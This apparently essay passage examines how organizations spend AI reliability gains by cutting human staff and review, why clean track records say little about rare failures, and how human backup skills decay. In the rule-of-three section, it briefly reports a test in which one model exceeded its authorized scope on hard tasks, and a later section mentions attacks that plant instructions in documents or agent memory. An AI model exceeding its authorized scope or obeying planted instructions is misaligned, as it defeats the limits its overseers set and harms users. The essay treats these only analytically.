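*Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) describes how managers justify not investing in the ability to handle surprises. They reason that surprises are rare and that the record keeps improving. When staff respond badly to a surprise, managers blame them for not following the rules and enforce the rules more strictly, which makes staff less willing to improvise. Staff who handle surprises well make the work look easy, so managers at a distance may not notice it. A year of nearly perfect AI performance would strengthen the argument that surprises are rare and the record is improving, but it would not make the remaining surprises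 any easier to handle.

Woods called these arguments empirically wrong, but the essay supports that judgment with examples, not a comparison between organizations. Its evidence comes from fields such as web operations, where outages are common and engineers often have to improvise. Graceful extensibility becomes a circular explanation if we attribute it to every organization that survived a surprise and to none that failed. To avoid this, a researcher could score organizations in unannounced drills and then wait for real surprises. If the high scorers coped no better than the others, there would be good reason to doubt the theory.

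### How much of a safety gain people give back

All four ideas suggest that people will use up part of a safety improvement. Economists and traffic researchers have tried to measure how much, usually under the name of risk compensation. We can write the share given back as

offset = 1 − (actual fall in losses) / (fall expected if nobody changed their behavior)

An offset of 0 means people kept the whole safety gain, and an offset of 1 means they used all of it for something else. With the AI dispatcher and a full staff, the county's expected loss would have fallen from 0.01 to 0.0001. The moderate cuts left it at 0.005, an offset of about one half. The deep cuts raised it to 0.1, an offset of about 10, which means they added about ten times as much expected loss as the AI dispatcher would have removed with a full staff.

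Flood protection is a close parallel. A levee keeps out the common floods, people build on the dry land behind it, and a flood that overtops the levee then destroys far more than it would have before. The geographer Gilbert White described this pattern, now called the levee effect, in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945). Pinter (2005), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back on U.S. Floodplains*, counted about 28,000 new homes on land that the great Midwestern flood of 1993 had covered. The count shows how quickly exposure can grow, but it doesn't measure how much new building offset the levees' protection, because some of those homes might have been built without better levees.

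In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, Peltzman (1975) estimated an offset close to 1 for the American car safety rules of the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices, but Peltzman found no reduction in deaths. Over time, deaths appeared to fall among car occupants and rise among pedestrians, as one would expect if protected drivers took more risks. Graham and Garber later reanalyzed the data and found that the result depended heavily on how Peltzman specified the statistical model, and that under reasonable alternatives the rules saved lives.

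In a more controlled test, a Munich taxi company fitted some of its cars with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver steer during hard braking, and left otherwise identical cars without them. Aschenbrenner and colleagues, whose work Rasmussen cited, recorded 747 accidents over three years and found no significant difference in accident rates between the two groups. Observers who rode along without telling the drivers their purpose saw sharper turns and less careful driving in the cars with anti-lock brakes. The drivers had apparently used the better brakes to make faster trips. When the company later made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with bad records, accidents fell.

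Drivers who wore seat belts, by contrast, offset little and possibly none of the safety gain by driving less carefully. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared American states as their laws and rates of belt use changed. Greater belt use reduced total deaths, although by less than the government had estimated. If belted drivers had become careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but Cohen and Einav found no significant increase.

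People may offset none of a safety gain or all of it. In *Risky Business*, Hedlund (2000) proposed that they compensate more when they notice a safety measure, when it affects how they do the task, when they have something to gain by changing their behavior, and when they are free to change it. Taxi drivers could feel the brakes working and earned more by driving faster. A seat belt doesn't help a car corner or stop, so it gives the driver little to exploit. The Munich company's repair charges suggest that who pays for the accident also matters.

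On these criteria, an organization with a reliable AI is more like the taxi driver than the seat-belt wearer. Its managers can see the low failure rate on a dashboard and turn it into savings by cutting staff, while callers or customers bear much of the harm from a failure. A fixed staffing requirement would reduce the offset by preventing those cuts. However, this argument extrapolates from drivers to budget offices, which may calculate more carefully. Giving up some of the safety gain can also be worthwhile, as when the county spends a saved salary on a paramedic.

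### Companies that adopted AI

Some companies have cut staff sharply after adopting AI. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let it cut its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, with some of the affected workers moving to other jobs. This fits the prediction that organizations will spend reliability gains, but it doesn't show how many of those workers Salesforce would have needed during an AI failure.

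Others reversed their cuts. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered service quality, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in July 2025 after introducing an AI voice bot, then withdrew them a month later. The staff union said call volumes were rising and team leaders had been answering phones.

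Both companies had cut people they needed on ordinary days, so the queues and complaints appeared within months. Drift can therefore stop or reverse when managers can see the boundary. Staff needed only during a day-long AI outage are easier to lose permanently, because service looks the same without them until the outage comes.

Software development provides much better measurements, because companies record every change to their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output here means pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Average monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to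 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The researchers attributed a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's own use of AI and couldn't determine how much of the rest was due to AI.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and people left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

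| Change from early 2025 to April 2026 | Approximate factor |
|---|---|
| All pull requests | 3.1 |
| Requests with a written human comment | 1.7 |
| Requests that no person reviewed | 9 |

The last two factors come from multiplying the total by the changing shares. People were commenting on more changes than before, as the law of stretched systems predicts, but roughly nine times as many changes passed without any human review. Much of the decline in review coverage followed from the officer's choice to double output. The company then added to the decline by routing some changes through automated approval.

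Despite all this, the code doesn't seem to have become worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This is evidence against the idea that cutting human review quickly lets in many more bad changes. It also weakens the claim that tools can't make work faster without making it less careful, since the company was checking nearly every change automatically. If AI reviewers catch what people used to catch, the company has replaced one protection with another rather than simply reducing its safety margin.

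The evidence is weaker on rare failures. He and colleagues warned that their measures miss incidents and defects that nobody has found yet, and that they studied one company with unusually generous AI budgets. Reversals mostly reflect problems that somebody noticed soon after a change. A flaw that leaks customer data once in ten years could pass both human and AI review and hardly affect the reversal rate. The extra human review may have been unnecessary, or it may have been margin in the strict sense, useful only in conditions that didn't arise during the study. Researchers would have to follow severe incidents across many companies for much longer to tell which.

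Review has thinned at other organizations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations, many of them AI developers. People formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The share for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Comments per thousand lines fell much more. By June 2026, reviewers made 36% as many on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no trace of AI. Cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, so this drop doesn't by itself prove that reviewers became careless. The drop on changes with no trace of AI suggests either that reviewers were busier in general or that much AI use leaves no trace.

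Some buffers are shrinking for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. Goldstein used to wait before installing software updates so that other organizations would find the faults first, but argues that waiting is now too risky because attackers use AI to exploit known flaws within days. Cost pressure also matters. Goldstein cites a 2026 KPMG survey in which 62% of American technology leaders said pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced trade-offs in areas such as security. The survey doesn't show how much of that pressure came from AI.

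### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine tight coupling with interactive complexity, in which parts affect one another in ways nobody expects. In his view, better safety devices don't solve the problem, because they add complexity and often just let those in charge run the system faster or in worse weather.

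Perrow argued that organizations face two conflicting demands over control, and he thought none could satisfy both at once. When parts interact unexpectedly, the people on the spot need freedom to work out what is happening and improvise. But when a fault spreads within seconds, everyone has to follow a drilled response from the center.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that appeared to preserve expensive margins. They spent long periods observing American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which they called high reliability organizations. Rasmussen recounts that a carrier's crew followed formal rank in ordinary conditions, switched to a different structure when flight operations became intense, and used a third in emergencies. During intense operations, many people had overlapping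 duties, so one person could catch another's mistake. This is strong evidence that an organization can preserve such margins for years, and it contradicts any version of the drift theory that treats their loss as inevitable.

Followers of Perrow objected that good records can conceal near disasters. The political scientist Scott Sagan found many in the history of American nuclear weapons, which he searched for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed interceptors believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway. The alarm network was a safety measure, but it had created a new way for an accident to start.

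Both theories are hard to refute. Perrow didn't specify how often accidents should occur, so a decade without one doesn't contradict his theory. The Berkeley group chose organizations partly for their clean records, and luck may have contributed to those records. The two views are also compatible to some extent, because an organization can maintain its margins for decades and still have an accident that they don't cover.

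The Berkeley organizations also faced less pressure to cut costs than most companies do. The navy doesn't compete for customers, and Diablo Canyon belonged to a regulated utility whose customers couldn't easily switch. A bank trying to run its call center for less than its competitors has a weaker reason to keep people whose value shows only during a rare failure.

Air traffic control still gives up output to preserve its margin. During the nationwide ground stop of November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration held planes on the ground instead of trying to keep traffic moving with less information.

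## What a good track record shows about rare failures

A year with few known errors is good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. Managers who cut a safety margin can usually point to a good record. The county in the example concluded that four call-takers would be enough after a year in which twenty found almost nothing to correct.

### The rule of three

Suppose an AI fails with probability p on each decision, independently of the others. The chance that it makes n decisions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were so high that this chance fell below 5%, a perfect record would be surprising, so statisticians rule out such values of p with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, known as the rule of three.

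After ten thousand flawless decisions, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,333. At a million decisions a day, that would be 300 failures a day, though the true rate may be far lower.

The same caution applies to a test score of zero. OpenAI tested whether its models go beyond their authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. This is a large improvement whatever the size of the test. But a score of 0% is consistent with a true rate of up to 3% if the test had 100 independent cases, or 0.3% if it had 1,000.

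For outages, the county has to count days instead of decisions. A year without an outage is consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 122 days, hardly better than the old system's 1 in 100. Since the old system lost an average of 0.01 units a day, we can calculate how much harm per failure the county could accept and still be confident of doing no worse.

| Time without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Harm per failure that keeps expected loss at 0.01 |
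|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 122 days | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 1 in 609 days | 6 |
| 41 years | 1 in 5,000 days | 50 (moderate cuts) |
| 821 years | 1 in 100,000 days | 1,000 (deep cuts) |

A planner could object that 95% confidence is too strict for a budget decision. If the county starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, its best estimate after n perfect days is about 1/n, a third of the upper limit. One perfect year would then justify accepting a harm of about 3.7 units per failure, still far below the 50 units under the moderate cuts. On the same assumption, a perfect year is followed by another only about half the time.

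If the county knows how the software works or how it has performed elsewhere, it could reasonably start from a more favorable estimate. Its confidence would then come mostly from that knowledge and very little from its own good year. A vendor serving 82 counties could collect 82 years of experience in one year only if outages in different counties were independent, and they aren't when every county relies on the same service.

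### What testing can't establish

Software engineers faced this problem decades before modern AI. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that they began their work on it because some safety-critical systems had to average less than one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one system or 342 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

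Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined two possible shortcuts. One is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs. They found that such models still need far too much testing. The remaining bugs appear least often, so there is little data on the failures that matter most to the forecast.

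The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't confirm independence at such low failure rates. Testers would have to watch for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the finished system.

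Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that combining testing, models of the system's structure and evidence of good engineering practice can support stronger claims than any one of these methods, but not claims of a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, even though another part states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

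Software may be much more reliable than these results allow engineers to prove. The results also matter little for many uses of AI. A company that can tolerate one wrong refund in a thousand needs only about 3,000 representative test cases without an error. It would also be unfair to demand proof of one failure in a billion hours only of the AI, since nobody has tested a room of twenty call-takers to that standard.

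### Errors that people caught

The county's record also came from a year when twenty people were checking the AI's work. Suppose the AI errs once in 1,000 calls and the call-takers catch 95% of its errors. The log then shows one bad outcome per 20,000 calls. If the county removes the call-takers, bad outcomes rise twentyfold, even though the AI hasn't changed.

If people catch a share c of the AI's errors, removing those people multiplies failures by 1/(1 − c). The factor is 2 if they catch half and 100 if they catch 99%. Better checkers therefore produce a cleaner log, but removing them does more harm. The rule of three is also less reassuring here, because it limits only the combined failure rate of the AI and its checkers. After 10,000 checked calls without a bad outcome, that rate could still be 1 in 3,333. If the checkers catch 95% of errors, the AI alone could be making a mistake in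 one call out of 167.

Companies can have the same difficulty when they measure AI agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes OpenAI's data on how its staff used agents in 2026. Measured success rates generally rose between January and July. But among the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. If all the tasks that got help would have failed without it, the unassisted success rate for tasks of that length was less than half the measured rate. Some interventions probably only saved time, so the true difference is likely smaller.

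Rabanser and colleagues think this kind of human review explains why programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants that were still unreliable. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be useful when someone reviews its work but unacceptable when nobody does.

The multiplier rises with the share of errors that only people would catch. That share may have been small at the company He and colleagues studied, where the code didn't seem to get worse as human review decreased. People also sometimes overrule an AI that is right, and removing them prevents those errors. A log of final outcomes combines the two effects, but a county can estimate each one if its call-takers write down their own decision before they see the AI's and someone later judges which was correct.

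### New versions, new callers and attackers

A track record applies to the system and conditions that produced it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that reliability evidence expires when the model, its data or its connected tools change. They recommend documenting every change and retesting whatever it affects, including changes that a self-improving system makes to itself. If the county's vendor releases a new version every three months, the county never has more than about 90 days of experience with the current one. Even 90 days without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 30 days. Experience with older versions is still some evidence, but somebody has to judge how similar the versions are.

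A failure may not require a faulty component. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Each part works as designed, and testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

Cutting staff can change the AI's work. The New Orleans software takes only overflow calls from people near a crash that someone has already reported. If the city let its call-takers go, the software would also receive calls about a stroke or from a frightened child, and even a perfect record on crash calls would be poor evidence of how it would handle them.

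Attackers make past failure rates even less useful. If an AI mishandles one ordinary message in a million because of an unusual phrase, an attacker who finds the phrase can put it in every message and make the AI fail every time. Pan and colleagues describe attacks that plant instructions in documents or in an agent's stored memory, where they can affect its actions long after the original text is gone. Ordinary use reveals little about such weaknesses unless attackers have already been trying to exploit them.

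### Clustered and severe errors

An AI dispatcher that makes 100 errors in 100,000 calls over a year is 99.9% accurate. A small staff can correct the errors if they come at about two a week, but not if all 100 come in one evening. The yearly accuracy is the same in both cases.

A record also contains less evidence when failures cluster. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 calls over ten days without a failure, and its typical fault would spoil every call that day. The county has then seen only ten independent trials, so the highest plausible failure rate is about 26% of days rather than one call in 3,333.

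Pan and colleagues found clustering in older data on self-driving cars. They analyzed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when test cars in California left autonomous mode. If these events had been independent and equally likely on every mile, the variance of the monthly counts would have roughly equaled their average. The variance was about twice the average for Waymo and three times the average for Pony AI, but close to the average for Cruise and Zoox. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but the fall was not statistically significant after allowing for clustering. Pony AI and Cruise still showed improvement after the correction.

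Severe errors are a separate problem because a test may not produce any. Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent five times on 26 customer-service tasks, or 130 basic runs. An agent that failed disastrously in 1% of runs would have about a 27% chance of completing all 130 without a disaster. They found that severe violations were rare and that the newest models broke far fewer rules, which is encouraging. But a test of this size can't show whether disasters happen once in a thousand runs or once in a million.

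### How reliable AI agents are now

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Besides the customer-service tasks, they used 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks.

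They scored consistency by repeating each task five times and averaging (2q − 1)² over the tasks, where q is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent gets 1 on a task if every run has the same result, 0.36 if four of the five succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Scores stayed low even for the best models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents handled technical faults such as timeouts well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Their stated confidence matched their average accuracy better than before. On the general tasks, however, it had become no better at separating successes from failures, and a manager would need that to decide which cases a person should check.

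The study covers only two sets of tasks, and its newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6 Astra. An agent can also be consistently wrong, so these scores measure its predictability more than the harm it does.

The nonprofit METR measures how long a task an AI can complete, counting length as the time a human expert would need. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which its fitted curve predicts success half the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to the METR results that tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*.

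METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two figures gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. This is only a rough illustration of how quickly the usable task length shrinks as the required reliability rises.

Horizons have grown much longer since then. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. A longer horizon should also make short tasks more reliable. If the curve kept GPT-5's shape and the 50% horizon reached 40 hours, success on 25-minute tasks would rise from 80% to about 98%, which still means about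 one failure in forty.

These estimates depend on a curve that may have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily after that. The horizons of the best models are also uncertain because the tests contain few very long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models are becoming harder to measure.

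AI may perform much worse in ordinary work than on tests that a computer can grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of the length of task AI can complete with 80% success. The benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's in-house data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure from Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general capability index, and the in-house figures would be too low if some of the tasks were impossible for anyone. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason for an organization to measure reliability on its own work before cutting staff.

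### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis have a much stronger record. In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through the end of June. It estimated that they had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% lower than for human drivers.

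The crash counts are small but sufficient for this comparison. Waymo's safety hub reports a 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes over the roughly 220 million miles through March, or 47 fewer, which implies about 50 for human drivers and about 3 for Waymo. Waymo could have had 3 by chance even if its long-run average for that distance were as high as 9, but 9 would still be a reduction of more than 80%. These miles also avoid the main problem with the county's log, because nobody was at the wheel to correct the car.

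The record is less informative about deaths. Even without a single fatal crash, 270 million miles would be consistent with a rate of one per 90 million miles, close to the American average of a little over one death per 100 million. The record is even less informative about faults that affect the whole fleet. If a bad software update reached every car overnight, the relevant number of trials would be the number of updates, not miles.

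The results also apply only to the places where the cars drove. Quartz (2026) reported that the research had passed peer review, but that analysts noted the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for as the company expands to 15 cities. The cars may well be just as safe in new cities, but their record elsewhere can't fully establish that.

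### Getting better evidence

Defenders of AI reply that gathering evidence need not take centuries. Using a system more helps, but slowly, because cutting the highest plausible failure rate to a tenth takes ten times as many failure-free trials. Simulation can be much faster. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, in which engineers focus on difficult conditions such as bad weather, corrupted data or broken tools.

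Suppose a severe storm hits the county on one day in 1,000, and the AI dispatcher gets through 3,000 varied simulated storms without failing. Its failure rate in a storm is then at most about 1 in 1,000, so storms should cause a failure on at most about one day in a million. Establishing the same limit from real operation would take about 8,200 years without a failure. The calculation is valid only if the simulated storms resemble real ones, and it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how the dispatcher would handle other events that nobody thought to simulate.

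Near misses can also help estimate the risk of accidents, because there are more of them. If one near miss in a hundred usually becomes a crash, a hundred near misses indicate the risk even before the first crash. But the ratio may differ for an AI. Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones, so applying the human ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes would have predicted 3.6 times as many serious crashes as occurred. The method overestimated the danger in that case, but it would underestimate the danger from an AI that made few small mistakes and occasional enormous ones.

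A staged rollout limits harm while evidence accumulates. Waymo puts a specialist in the car while it tests a new vehicle model, and it carries only its employees when it first starts driverless service in a city. The county could likewise go from twenty call-takers to sixteen and then twelve, stopping if delays or errors increased. This would reveal common problems early, while enough people remained to deal with them. It probably wouldn't reveal a failure that happens on one day in 10,000, because even the sixteen years of gradual budget cuts were more likely than not to pass without one.

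## How human backup fails when it is needed

A county might install an AI dispatcher and keep four call-takers as backup. If the AI fails, they may no longer have the skill or attention to take over, or there may be too few of them to handle the sudden load of calls. Callers won't notice either problem while the AI is working.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the loss of skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machinery and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both harder.

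Manual skill fades without practice. Operators also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so people who only watch stop learning. When the automation fails, the process is often in an unusual state, and the operator needs more skill than manual control used to require. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over because of an alarm doesn't have that time.

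Watching is difficult because people can't concentrate for long on something that rarely changes. Bainbridge cited laboratory research in which even highly motivated people stopped watching effectively after about half an hour.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, and that their successors wouldn't have that experience. All four of the county's call-takers once sent out ambulances by hand, but someone hired five years later may never have done it. Bainbridge argued from observation and didn't measure how much or how quickly people's skills decline.

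### Experiments on taking over

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments in which people worked with different degrees of automation, from software that gathered and analyzed information to software that recommended an action or carried it out. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse, and they also understood the situation less well. These losses were most likely to occur when the software went from analyzing information to choosing actions.

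On this evidence, the county would keep a better fallback if the software showed call-takers where the caller was and what was probably wrong but left them to choose the ambulance, although this would save less staff time.

Laboratory experiments of this kind mostly use volunteers who have practiced a simulated task for a few hours. They can show that people lose track of what is going on, but they provide little evidence about how skills built over years decay. The automation also has to fail far more often than a good AI would, because at a realistic failure rate researchers could wait decades to see a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator and didn't find it. Thorough training may protect professionals, or the effect may have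 been too small for a simulator study to detect.

### Pilots without the autopilot

Airline pilots are a better test of long-term skill, because many have flown with an autopilot for years. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognizing a failed instrument. These mental skills seemed to depend on how actively a pilot followed the flight while the automation was flying.

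The study had no measurements from before the pilots began using automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) is less reassuring about manual flying. Its 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a manual instrument approach, and long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. The two groups also fly different aircraft and schedules, so lack of practice may not explain the whole difference.

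The best-known failure of this kind is Air France Flight 447. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. Usable speed readings came back within about a minute, but the plane hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

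France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reported in 2012 that neither co-pilot had received training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They never recognized the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning then misled them, because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and restarted when a co-pilot correctly lowered the nose.

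Bainbridge's argument fits this accident well, but the BEA also examined 13 earlier cases in which crews of similar Airbus planes had lost their speed readings at cruising altitude, and all of those crews kept control. Most crews could still take over from the automation, although this one failed completely.

### Watching for rare errors

The call-takers may also be there to catch the AI's mistakes, and these become harder to notice as they become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After many pictures without a tool, they gave up searching sooner.

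A more reliable AI would still be an improvement if its checkers behaved like these volunteers. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. With the miss rates above, uncaught errors fall from 16 per 1,000 cases to 3. Uncaught errors would have fallen to 1.6 if people had stayed as alert as before, so lapses of attention reduce the gain by only about a tenth. But these lapses weaken the argument for keeping a human check as the main protection, because a person who misses 30% of errors removes much less risk than the 95% detection rate in the county's earlier example suggests.

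Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, objected that many of the misses were keypress errors by people who had got into the habit of pressing the "nothing there" key. Most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But the effect has also appeared among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added test mammograms to radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists saw the same cases in a set where half showed cancer.

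An AI's suggestion can mislead a checker who is paying attention. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The experiment included far more wrong suggestions than a good AI would make, and rarer errors might give radiologists even less reason to be suspicious.

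AI can also reduce human checking without making the combined result worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants. AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, and detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common than with standard reading. The trial measured the AI and the radiologists together, so it does not show how well the reduced reading would work if the AI began to miss cancers.

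### Colonoscopy after AI

The most discussed evidence of skill loss from modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after it arrived.

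Before doctors began using an AI tool, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopy patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that regular AI use had made the doctors less focused when they had to search without it.

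The study had no comparison group of centers without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening program and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), argued that this heavier workload might explain the drop in detection. Detection rates also fell most at the centers where they had started highest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

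Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with the AI switched on, compared with 28.4% before the tool was introduced. If the doctors had merely come to depend on the AI, we might expect switching it on to restore the old rate. Either their own searching had declined by more than the tool could make up for, or the patients or working conditions had also changed. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, although there were too few to rule out a moderate decline.

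A newer trial found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
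|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse at the end than at the start. The experienced doctors' small decline was not statistically significant, but the result is consistent with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large in relative terms as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also described a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which detection without AI didn't decline. The doctors may have improved with experience during that time, which could have hidden some loss.

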